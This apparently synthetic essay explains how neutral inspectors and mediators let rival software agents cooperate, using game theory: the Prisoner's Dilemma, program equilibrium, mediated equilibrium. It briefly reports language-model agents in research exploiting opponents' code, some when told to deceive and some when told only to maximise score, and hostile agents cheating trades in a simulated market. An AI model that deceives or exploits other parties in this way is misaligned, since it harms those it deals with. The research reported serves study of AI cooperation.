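# Neutral mediators that inspect two parties' code and report only a verdict

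## Why two rival programs might want an inspector between them

An inspector is a third program, device or institution that reads the code of two parties who do not trust each other and announces only whether a condition they agreed on beforehand holds. The parties are software agents, or the people and companies that own them. Both hear the verdict, which is usually yes or no, and neither sees the other's program. The idea draws on game theory, cryptography and a long-running discussion of how AI systems might come to trust each other, and the problem it addresses can be written as a table of eight numbers.

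### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two parties each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a short survey of his work on games between agents, uses these payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

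A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either party could defect and get 6 instead of 4. If only one party cooperates, it gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, so that is not an equilibrium either. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, where a party that switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

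Defection is also strictly dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (6 against 4 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if it defects). A party therefore has reason to defect even if it thinks well of its rival. Both parties then end up with 1 when each could have had 4. As Tennenholtz points out, they would both gain by switching together, but a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from switching alone, and the parties have no means of switching jointly. Promises do not help, because a party that believes its rival's promise to cooperate still gains 2 by breaking its own.

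Language models play the one-shot game much as the theory predicts. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four dilemmas of this kind, with somewhat different payoffs, and found that the models defected throughout, regardless of size and with or without explicit reasoning. Training agents to be kinder would work only if every owner agreed to it, and owners have good reasons not to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give the example of an agent with access to someone's finances, which should not give away money without permission.

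The alternative is to change the game. Parties who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, parties with a visible record have a reputation to protect, and parties who can sign contracts can attach payments to each outcome. But Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation from repeated play deteriorated drastically once partners varied. Reputation requires a history that others can see, and a contract is worth little unless someone can enforce the payments. Two agents that meet once, over something valuable, with no court to enforce a contract, may be unable to use any of these methods.

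### Reading a rival's code

Software agents seem to have a way out that people lack, since a rival can read a program before it acts. In AXRP's podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes a game in which each side submits a program that receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects based on that code. The test may be sensible, such as whether the other program looks cooperative, or arbitrary, such as whether its fifth character is an "a". The code is better than a promise because it is what will make the move. Rational parties can then cooperate even in a single round, in a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs from which neither party gains by switching alone. For a long time, the difficulty was in reading the code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 open tournament in which the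 top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have made such reading more reliable. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, the best model was right about 88% of the time.

A party may still refuse to let a rival read its code, because the rival would learn far more than whether the program will cooperate. A purchasing agent's code may contain the highest price its owner will pay, and a seller who has read that number will open with it. The code may also contain methods that the owner spent years developing, instructions that a client gave in confidence, and mistakes that a rival could exploit. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents rewrite their programs over ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's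 previous program. Agents told to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in what they read, but agents told only to maximise their score also did so to some extent. After the opening round, only 9.9% of the new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's last one. The cooperative agents' losses were moderate, and the exact figures deserve little weight because all the agents ran on one model and another language model classified the programs. The general pattern is hardly surprising, though. Disclosure also can't be undone, so the rival keeps what it has learned even if the deal falls through.

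### An inspector at work

Suppose two payment-card companies, Alder and Birch, lose money to the same fraudsters. Each has an agent that could send the other its list of suspect accounts every night. A full list takes work to prepare and exposes something about the company's customers, while a list padded with stale entries takes almost no work and exposes almost nothing. If both send full lists, each gains 4. If one sends a full list and gets a padded one in return, it gains 0 and the other gains 6. If both send padded lists, each gains 1.

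Neither company will show the other its agent's code, because the code contains its rules for spotting fraud. So they agree that each program must send its full list if an inspector announces yes and padding if it announces no, and both give the inspector their code to check. The inspector reads the two programs, announces yes and erases its copies. That night both agents send their full lists. If Birch's programmers had slipped in a line that padded the list after a yes, the inspector would have announced no, and Alder's agent would have sent padding. Alder would not have seen that line or any other part of Birch's code.

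The inspector sent no lists itself, and it had no power to fine anyone. The whole of its contribution was one bit.

### Advising, acting and certifying

In game theory, a "mediator" is usually a third party that the parties may choose to use and that behaves in a way fixed in advance. Mediators differ greatly in what they can do for the parties.

Some mediators only give advice. The standard model is the correlated equilibrium, which Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008) explain in *On the Value of Correlation* using a trusted administrator. The administrator picks a recommendation for each party by a publicly known random rule, and the result is a correlated equilibrium if each party does best to follow its own recommendation when the others follow theirs. The parties are free to disobey. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) models a weak mediator of this sort, which a player can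 ignore, or can consult before playing something else. Advice is useful to parties who mainly need to avoid a collision, such as two drivers at a crossing with a traffic light. It is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, whatever the advice, a party gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector.

An acting mediator makes the move on behalf of any party that authorises it. This is enough to solve the dilemma, since the mediator can cooperate for one party on condition that the other has authorised it too. Every party may then do best by authorising the mediator, an outcome game theorists call a mediated equilibrium. But Alder and Birch would have to give up control, by handing the mediator their lists or at least the power to send them. An owner who will not let a rival read its agent's code may be just as reluctant to let a stranger run the agent, although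 people often accept such arrangements with brokers.

An inspector certifies the submitted programs by announcing a fact about them, and leaves every move to the parties. Unlike an adviser, it gives each party information about what the other's program will do, and a program can base its own choice on that information. But an inspector must see the code, including everything the parties were trying to hide from each other, so they have to trust it with their secrets. An adviser can work without the code if it knows the game, and a simple acting mediator can do so if it knows who has authorised it.

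The number of bits a third party announces does not determine its role. In the tournaments that Glass ran, a language model read two strategy documents and returned a binary decision, either to share a sum of money or to take it all. That decision was one player's move, so the model was acting for that player, and it had nothing to conceal because everyone could read everyone's strategy. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes program equilibrium as a game with a mediator that obtains the players' source code and reveals it before they commit to an action. That mediator discloses the code without judging it, whereas an inspector judges the code and discloses little more than its verdict.

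### Where the idea comes from

Cryptographers have long judged protocols against an imaginary trusted third party that cannot be corrupted. Everyone sends it their secrets, and it returns only the answer to an agreed question. Secure computation tries to get the same result without the third party. The participants exchange messages among themselves, and the protocol counts as secure if they learn no more than the third party would have told them.

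Game theorists describe mediators in similar terms. Tennenholtz's mediators cannot enforce anything, and their strength lies in their reliability. One kind only promises payments if certain outcomes occur. It can sometimes bring about a desired outcome without paying anything, by promising money for outcomes that the promise itself prevents, but this works only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to offer each party at least 2 for cooperating with a cooperator, to match the payoff of 6 for defecting against one, and would then have to pay both. That expense is one reason to look at mediators that act or certify instead. All these models assume that the mediator is reliable.

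Participants in online discussions about AI worried that although one AI can easily send another a file of source code, the recipient may have no way to know that the file is the program now running, or the one that will be running next week. One participant suggested reading the machine's memory directly. A second suggested auditing its logs, but admitted that a log might show that certain code ran without showing that nothing else ran beside it. Another proposal was for the two AIs to build a joint agent on neutral ground, with both watching the construction.

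One contributor sketched a program much like an inspector. Two AIs create a watchdog whose code both can read but whose working memory neither can. Each gives it live access to its own code, and the watchdog publishes only whether each AI is currently keeping to the rules. If one AI pads its code with junk to make it too long to check, the watchdog reports that its own resources have run short, and the other AI can decide what to infer from that. These sketches appeared in comment threads and had no experiments to support them, but they directly addressed the part that the formal models had assumed away.

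### What the story takes for granted

The story of Alder and Birch went smoothly because it skipped the hard parts. Alder acted on a yes without seeing any of the evidence for it, and Birch could have swapped its program an hour after the inspection. Whether a bare verdict gives a rational party enough reason to cooperate depends on what the condition covers, what the programs do after a no, and whether the inspected program is the one that plays.

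The secrecy was not perfect either. Alder knows whether its own program meets the condition. If it does, Alder can infer from a "no" verdict that Birch's program failed, which Birch may not have wanted to admit. A company that could submit a series of altered programs and get a verdict each time might learn much more.

The story also did not say what the inspector was. It could be a cryptographic protocol with no third party, a sealed chip, an AI model or a firm of auditors, and each would fail in different ways. An inspector might pass a program that violates the condition or reject one that meets it.

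Finally, both companies would need reason to believe that the inspector ran the agreed procedure, gave the correct verdict and kept their code confidential. It might still test for a condition that favors Alder's style of programming, or make most of its mistakes at Birch's expense. Birch would want to check for that before handing anything over, and Alder's assurance probably wouldn't be enough.

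## Mediators that act for the parties, and mediated equilibrium

An acting mediator can get two rivals to cooperate without reading their code, provided they let it move for them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the model in 2006 and published the journal version as *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator cannot fine or pay anyone, or forbid anything. It influences the outcome only through the moves it makes for those who ask it to.

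### Messages, rules and the freedom to stay out

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact version of the definition. Each party *i* has a finite set of messages, *Mᵢ*, that it may send to the mediator. For every possible group *C* of senders, the mediator has a rule, *c_C*, which takes the group's messages and returns the moves it will make for the members. The rule can be a lottery over joint moves, so the mediator may toss a coin to decide which of two members cooperates and which defects. A party that sends no message chooses its own move.

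The two card companies, Alder and Birch, could form three groups: both companies, Alder alone and Birch alone. A mediator for them is a set of three rules, one for each group, published before either company decides whether to use it. A company authorises the mediator by sending it a message, and the mediator then makes that company's move. The company can therefore cheat only by staying out because, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, it can't pretend to authorise the mediator and then do something else.

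Messages can carry information, such as how long Alder's list is this week, but they don't have to. A minimal mediator accepts only one message from each party, which amounts to "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a minimal mediator can support any mediated equilibrium. It can replace a mediator that accepts many messages by treating each party's authorisation as the message that party sent in equilibrium. A party that authorises then gets what it got before, and a party that stays out meets the same response as before. The only change is that the parties can no longer send other messages, and taking options away from a party can't give it a new reason to deviate.

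### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

The mediator for Alder and Birch follows a simple protocol. If both authorise it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that one. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, describe this as a conditional contract that adds one new strategy to the game and leaves the original payoffs alone. With A's payoff first in each cell, the enlarged game looks like this:

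| | B cooperates | B defects | B authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A authorises** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

The four cells at the top left are the old game. If A authorises and B plays for itself, the mediator defects for A, so A's bottom row matches its defecting row in the first two columns. In the bottom-right cell, the mediator cooperates for both.

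If B cooperates, A gets 6 by either defecting or authorising. If B defects, A gets 1 by doing either. If B authorises, A gets 1 by defecting and 4 by authorising. Authorising therefore weakly dominates defecting, since it is never worse and is better in one case. It also gives A more than cooperating unaided, whatever B does (6 against 4, 1 against 0, and 4 against 0). The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B, and mutual authorisation is a mediated equilibrium in which each party gets 4.

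Authorising only weakly dominates defecting. If Alder is sure that Birch will defect, Alder gets 1 whether it defects or authorises, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the enlarged game. But that equilibrium is fragile, because if Alder thinks there is any chance *p* that Birch will authorise, it expects to get 3*p* more by authorising than by defecting, and it loses nothing if Birch doesn't authorise.

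The arrangement depends on the mediator defecting when only one party authorises it. If it instead cooperated for anyone who authorised it, Birch could stay out and defect, which would leave Alder with 0 and give Birch 6 rather than the 4 it would get by authorising. Birch would therefore stay out, and so would Alder. Under the actual rule, punishing a party that stays out also doesn't hurt the lone authoriser, because the mediator makes the same move the authoriser would have made for itself, though this often isn't true in larger games.

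### Groups, and games with more than two parties

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed strong equilibrium, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. It requires that no group of any size can switch strategies together and make every member strictly better off. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test because both parties would gain by switching together. Mutual authorisation passes because no cell in the enlarged table gives both parties more than 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz call such an outcome a strong mediated equilibrium.

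Strong equilibria rarely exist in games without mediators. Tennenholtz reports that a strong mediated equilibrium always exists in games that are both symmetric and balanced, and that it gives the highest total payoff the game allows. A game is symmetric if the parties have the same options and nothing depends on who is who. It is balanced if it has a non-empty core, which roughly means that the gains can be shared so that no group could do better by going off alone.

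The other result doesn't require balance, but it concerns a weaker kind of equilibrium. A *k*-strong mediated equilibrium has to withstand departures only by groups of up to *k* parties. In a symmetric game with *n* parties, one with the highest total payoff exists whenever *k*! divides *n*. If *k*! doesn't divide *n*, one may or may not exist, depending on the game. Since 1! is 1, every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium that is safe against single departures. With two parties, such as Alder and Birch, 2! divides 2, so a suitable mediator can also rule out joint departures. With three parties, there is no such guarantee even against pairs. Tennenholtz's example is the Israeli parliament, which has 120 members. Since 120 is 5!, groups of up to five are covered.

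Symmetry helps because the mediator can assign unequal roles by lottery. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, with *n* jobs and two machines. A job on the left machine has a cost slightly above 1. A job on the right machine has a cost of 0, unless all *n* jobs are there, in which case each has a cost of 1. Every job prefers the right machine whatever the others do, so they all choose it, for a total cost of *n*. If every job authorises the mediator, it sends one job, chosen at random, to the left machine and the rest to the right. Otherwise it sends all the jobs that authorised it to the right. With ten jobs and a left-hand cost of 1.1, if the other nine authorise the mediator, a job has an expected cost of 0.11 if it does too and at least 1 if it doesn't.

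The lottery works less well when the parties differ. Suppose Alder is much larger than Birch and gains 10 instead of 6 when it pads its list and Birch sends a full one. This outcome yields the largest total, but Birch gets 0 from it and can get 1 by staying out. The best a mediator can do is to impose this outcome with probability 3/4 and have both sides cooperate otherwise. Birch then expects exactly 1 and Alder 8.5, for a total of 9.5 instead of 10.

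The loss can be larger than half a point. For two jobs of different sizes, on machines whose cost rises in proportion to their load, Davis and colleagues proved that the best mediated equilibrium can cost up to about 1.21 times the optimum. If costs may rise in other ways, then in the worst case a mediator guarantees nothing better than the best Nash equilibrium. So the general existence results apply to interchangeable parties, which two companies in a real negotiation usually aren't.

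### What the mediator can see

The only information the mediator for Alder and Birch needs is who authorised it. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators that differ in what they can observe. A network router is the natural example of a well-informed mediator, because it observes every message that passes through it and can adapt its response to what the other parties are doing.

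Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, worked out how much difference this extra information makes in games where the parties' moves together select one outcome from a list, as in voting. They call a mediator simple if it knows only who has stayed out, and informed if it also knows what those parties are playing. An outcome is a mediated equilibrium if, whenever a group stays out, the mediator can respond so that at least one member is no better off. One member is enough because a group presumably won't form unless all its members gain.

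Their characterisation uses two notions of a group's power. A group is α-effective for a set of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that forces the result into the set whatever everyone else does. It is β-effective if, for each thing the others might do, it has a reply that brings the result into the set. The core under either notion is the set of outcomes that no group has both the power and the wish to overturn. Peleg and Procaccia proved that an informed mediator can sustain exactly the outcomes in the core under α-effectiveness, and a simple mediator exactly those in the core under β-effectiveness.

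The two halves match because only an informed mediator sees the rebels' plan before responding. The plan must therefore work against every response that mediator could choose. A simple mediator has to choose its punishment without seeing the plan, so the rebels need only a plan that works against that one punishment. This makes rebelling against a simple mediator easier, so a simple mediator can sustain fewer outcomes.

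In one of their examples, three voters rank five candidates, and the first voter can get its favourite elected by lying about its ranking. A mediator voting on behalf of the other two can respond by electing the candidate that all three like least. This threat keeps the first voter honest, but carrying it out would also hurt the other two. In another example, five voters each vote for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If three of them agree on a candidate, the mediator controls only the other two votes and cannot stop that candidate from winning.

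The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually easy by comparison. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that jointly authorising the mediator in that game is an equilibrium in group dominant strategies, meaning that whatever the remaining parties do, no group has a joint alternative that is better for all its members. They describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as, in a way, the only game where a mediator that sees only the list of authorisers can achieve this. Informed mediators can achieve it in some other games, such as those where each user of a facility gains when more users join. In many familiar settings, including job scheduling and network design, even an informed mediator can't generally achieve it.

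### Advice, payments and compulsion

Davis and colleagues note that an acting mediator can reproduce any of Aumann's correlated equilibria, which rest on advice alone. The mediator draws moves from the adviser's lottery, plays them for everyone who has authorised it, and does not punish anyone who hasn't. Advice alone cannot reproduce every mediated equilibrium, as the ten jobs show. An adviser could tell one of them to use the left machine, but that job would save money by ignoring the advice, so the arrangement would not be an equilibrium.

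Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study how much it costs a mediator to bring about an outcome by promising payments. An outcome has a *k*-implementation if such promises can make it the result of dominant strategies at a cost of *k*.

In Tennenholtz's example, two users each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half its value. The sponsor wants them on different services, so it promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now better for user 1 whether user 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). The slow service is better for user 2 whether user 1 chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). User 1 therefore chooses the fast service and user 2 the slow one, and the sponsor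 pays nothing.

The trick is free only because the users' separation was already a Nash equilibrium, so it would not be free for Alder and Birch. But Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that a mediator that can both promise payments and act for the parties can, at no cost, secure the outcome that is best for the worst-off party in any game where parties making the same choice get the same payoff.

An arbitrator that could observe every move and impose fines of any size could bring about whatever outcome it liked, and the parties would not need a mediator that acts for them. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz set that case aside because almost no real encounter between independent agents has such an authority, and they argue that results which assume less power apply more widely. The drawback is that an acting mediator can threaten only the harm that its clients' own moves can inflict.

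### Mediators among learning agents

The theorems assume parties that work out their best strategy in advance. Agents that learn by trial and error may never find the equilibrium, and until they do, the mediator actually carries out the punishments. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a booking platform where one diner refuses to let the platform choose a restaurant. A mediator built to punish would send everyone else to that diner's restaurant and spoil the evening for all of them.

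Their alternative asks each agent to submit a move and say whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for moves that would raise the total payoff of those who said yes and leave none of them worse off than under the submitted moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection pays 1 each and mutual cooperation pays 2, two agents can both submit "defect", say yes, and end up with 2 each. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector. In two-party games, an agent never does worse by saying yes than by submitting the same move and saying no, but this guarantee can fail with three or more parties.

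McAleer and colleagues compared the two designs in simulations. In random games with two agents, two moves each and payoffs drawn between 0 and 1, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto Mediator. It fell further behind as they added agents or moves, and in games with many moves very few agents authorised it. They also built a restaurant game from Yelp reviews in Massachusetts, in which the platform had to guess what diners liked. When its guesses were bad, diners stopped authorising the platform, and welfare fell back to roughly the level without a mediator. This is an advantage of voluntary use, at least for parties who can tell that they are being served badly. But the Pareto Mediator needs an estimate of everyone's payoffs, and rivals who hide their code may not want to supply one.

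Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator and the agents together by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The mediator's reward was the sum of the rewards of the agents that had authorised it. They used one-shot and multi-step versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and of a public good game. In their example Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5.

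A mediator trained only to maximise its clients' total often lost them. Some agents refused to authorise it because its objective differed from theirs, and others stayed out to exploit those who had joined. In a public good game, for example, if the remaining members still do best by contributing, a mediator that maximises only their total will keep contributing for them, and the agent that left will benefit without contributing. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added training constraints that rewarded the mediator for making authorisation worthwhile, and found that these addressed the problem. They also varied how long an authorisation lasted, and longer periods gave the mediator more power because agents could not leave whenever it suited them. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this work with a mediator that learns a separate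 objective for each agent.

### Payments between the parties, and markets of language models

Payments offer a way around the problem with unequal parties. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study payments made only between the parties, so no sponsor has to fund them. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gets 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other party gets 0. A party that plans to defect gets 0.8 more if its rival cooperates than if its rival also defects. The rival gives up only 0.2 by cooperating, so any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 would leave both better off.

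Without a mediator, a party to such a deal can use its payments to induce the others to comply while deviating itself. In the mediated version, the mediator combines the payments and prescribed strategies into one binding offer, which each party accepts or declines as a whole. Liu and colleagues prove that such offers can support any socially optimal outcome in any finite game, symmetric or not. Alder and Birch could then use the arrangement worth 10 to Alder and 0 to Birch every night, with Alder paying Birch part of its 10. Any payment from 1 to 9 leaves neither of them worse off than mutual defection. The theorem requires a mediator that can bind both the moves and the money, which is much more than the original model requires.

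Language models have also begun to design their own mediators. In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose a mediator and then held an approval vote to choose one. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, report that mediation and contracts sustained cooperation best in CoopEval, and they applied the proposal and voting procedure to a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing, and the agents were instructed that they owed each other no loyalty.

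The agents voted on what the mediator should do when both traders authorised it and when only one did. The mediator could complete the trade on the proposed terms, split the difference or cancel. Ng and Shen ran eight conditions for 200 rounds each, adding up to 16 hostile agents in stages, and mediation performed best. They then rewrote the hostile agents' instructions six times to find a better attack. The most effective version cut the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, and the market never collapsed.

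This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the mediator's effect as the three-by-three table does. The agents met repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them, so some of the cooperation may have come from ordinary retaliation. The hostile agents were also traders, and the mediator's decisions were carried out by the simulation software, which no attacker could bribe.

### If the mediator may betray one side

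The theorems also depend on the mediator following its published rules. Suppose the mediator for Alder and Birch secretly favours Birch. When both authorise it, it cooperates for Alder as agreed, but defects for Birch with probability *q*.

Alder now expects 4 − 4*q* from authorising and Birch expects 4 + 2*q*. If Alder doesn't authorise the mediator and defects, the mediator defects for Birch, its only client, and Alder gets 1, so Alder is better off authorising as long as *q* is below 3/4. At *q* = 1/2, Alder expects 2 and Birch expects 5, and Alder still prefers this mediator to none, even though it favours Birch. Ivanov and colleagues call a mediator's strategy fair if each agent that authorises the mediator expects at least what it would get by acting on its own, so this strategy would count as fair.

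How much cheating Alder can tolerate depends on how much it would lose from a betrayal. With Ivanov and colleagues' payoffs, where the victim of a lone defector gets −5, authorising the mediator is worth 2 − 7*q* and staying out is worth 0, so Alder should leave once *q* exceeds 2/7. A company that would be ruined if its full list reached the wrong hands should leave even when *q* is very small. Once Alder leaves, both companies return to mutual defection.

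The mediator could also break its rule for a lone authoriser. Suppose that when Alder authorises and Birch stays out and defects, the mediator cooperates for Alder with probability *r*. In the original payoffs, Alder then expects 1 − *r*, when it could have had 1 by defecting. Authorising therefore no longer weakly dominates defecting for any *r* above 0, and Alder has to consider how likely Birch is to join. Birch expects 1 + 5*r* from staying out if Alder authorises. Once *r* passes 3/5, this exceeds the 4 Birch would get from authorising, so mutual authorisation stops being an equilibrium, even if the mediator would act honestly when both companies authorise it.

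Alder can't learn *q* or *r* from the published rules, under which both should be zero. If the exchange happens only once, Alder's first evidence of a problem is a file full of stale accounts, and by then Birch has the full list.

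## How a bare verdict can support cooperation

An inspector cannot move for either party, but its verdict is enough to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the programs take the verdict as an input, the inspector checks the right condition, and the code it read is the code that runs. The argument builds on an older idea in which the programs read each other's code without an inspector.

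### Programs that recognise their own copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's model, the parties hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs them all and lets each refer to the text of the others. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposed a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

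If Alder and Birch both submit this program, the texts match and each company gets 4. If Birch submits anything else, the texts differ, Alder's program defects, and Birch gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The same trick works in other games. The parties pick a target outcome, and each program plays its part in it if all the texts match. If one party's text differs, the other programs hold that party to its minimax payoff, the lowest they can force on it. Tennenholtz proved that this supports any outcome in which every party gets at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games.

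Alder and Birch each have a minimax payoff of 1, because a company that defects never gets less. Mutual cooperation gives both companies well over 1, but some very lopsided deals also give each at least 1. If Alder always cooperates and Birch cooperates only a quarter of the time, Alder's expected payoff is 1 and Birch's is 5.5, and this is also a program equilibrium. How the parties might settle on one equilibrium is a question about neutrality.

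Comparing texts is also a crude test. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge point out in *Program Equilibrium* that many different texts can define the same program, so two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if their texts differed by a single space. They considered comparing what the programs do instead, but this is impossible in general for any realistic programming language. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, criticised the copy-matching equilibrium as fragile.

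Neural networks are even harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as incomprehensible to other agents. Reading each other's code also requires Alder and Birch to share it, which they have refused to do.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats programs as one kind of commitment device, alongside contracts, price guarantees and hired agents. In one example, two divorcing spouses each choose a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle amicably.

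Each flexible lawyer needs to learn only whether the other is flexible, not how the other prepares a case or what the client has confided.

Kalai and colleagues also let each party play the original game without committing to anything. They prove that, for any finite two-party game, a single collection of devices can support every payoff pair that is achievable by a joint lottery and gives each party at least its minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's programs cannot carry out joint lotteries. Suppose two parties each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If a shared fair coin decides which party fights, each expects 5. If each party instead fights independently with probability *p*, each expects 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3.125.

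The devices can produce the shared coin themselves. Each party submits a description of the lottery and a number between 0 and 1. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. As long as one party chooses its number uniformly at random, the result is uniform too, so the other party can't rig it. If the descriptions differ, each device carries out its punishment. The parties can therefore assign unequal roles by lottery, as they could with an acting mediator, without anyone moving on their behalf.

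### The verdict game

In the verdict game, each program receives only the inspector's verdict, not its rival's code, and outputs either cooperate or defect. The inspector first checks whether each program would cooperate if the verdict were yes. It announces yes if both would and no otherwise, and then both programs run.

Call a program honest if it cooperates on a yes and defects on a no. Suppose Birch submits the honest program. If programs don't toss coins, Alder has four to choose from:

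| Alder's program | Verdict | Alder's move | Birch's move | Alder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 |
| Always cooperates | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 |
| Always defects | No | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Defects on yes, cooperates on no | No | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

The honest program earns Alder 4, and no other program earns more. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Birch, and the pair of honest programs is an equilibrium. To exploit Birch, Alder would need a program that defects when Birch's program receives a yes, but any program that defects on a yes makes the verdict no. A program that chooses at random on a yes also fails the condition. If a company submits nothing, the inspector can announce no.

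The condition doesn't cover what a program does after a no verdict, but the equilibrium depends on it. If Birch's program always cooperated, Alder could submit one that always defects, cause a no, and collect 6. If Alder expects Birch's program either to always cooperate or to be honest, always defecting is better for Alder once the chance that it always cooperates exceeds 3/5. The same threshold applies to an acting mediator that might cooperate for a lone authoriser.

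This temptation disappears under a stricter condition, where a program passes only if it cooperates on a yes and defects on a no, as Alder and Birch agreed in the original story. The inspector then announces yes only if both programs are honest. Against a program that always cooperates, the honest program now receives a no, defects and gets 6. Its payoffs all match those for authorising the acting mediator in the three-by-three table. Submitting the honest program therefore weakly dominates constant defection, just as authorising did. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, for the same reason as before.

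In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a much more general result. Their programs receive only a number, which a mediator might supply, measuring how different the two submissions are. With a suitable measure, any outcome that gives each party more than its minimax payoff can be an equilibrium, even if both programs receive the same number and it can only be 0 or 1. In their construction, the signal is 0 if both parties have submitted designated programs and 1 otherwise. The designated programs play the target outcome if the signal is 0 and punish if it is 1. One well-chosen bit can thus support the same outcomes as full access to the rival's code. But they also show that a signal that never varies adds no equilibria to those of the original game.

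### Avoiding circular conditions

Conditional promises can easily be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two parties in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome does. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other device itself, not to the move it produces. A shop can safely promise to match any price that its competitor has posted, because the posted price doesn't depend on the promise.

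Programs that reason about each other face the same difficulty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates only if it finds a proof, within some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When DupocBot meets its own copy, this rule seems circular, because each copy's cooperation depends on proving the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. With a large enough limit on proof length, the two copies find their proofs and cooperate.

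This solution is elegant and doesn't require identical texts, but the reasoning is hard to extend. Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation of how a collection of such programs play each other runs to about 159,000 lines of machine-checked code, and some pairings are still unresolved. For example, one program cooperates with everyone except a single named opponent, and whether DupocBot cooperates with that program depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

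The verdict game needs none of this, because the inspector can check each program alone. It determines what Birch's program would do after a yes verdict, which doesn't depend on Alder's program. It does the same for Alder's program, combines the two findings and announces the verdict. The programs run only after the announcement.

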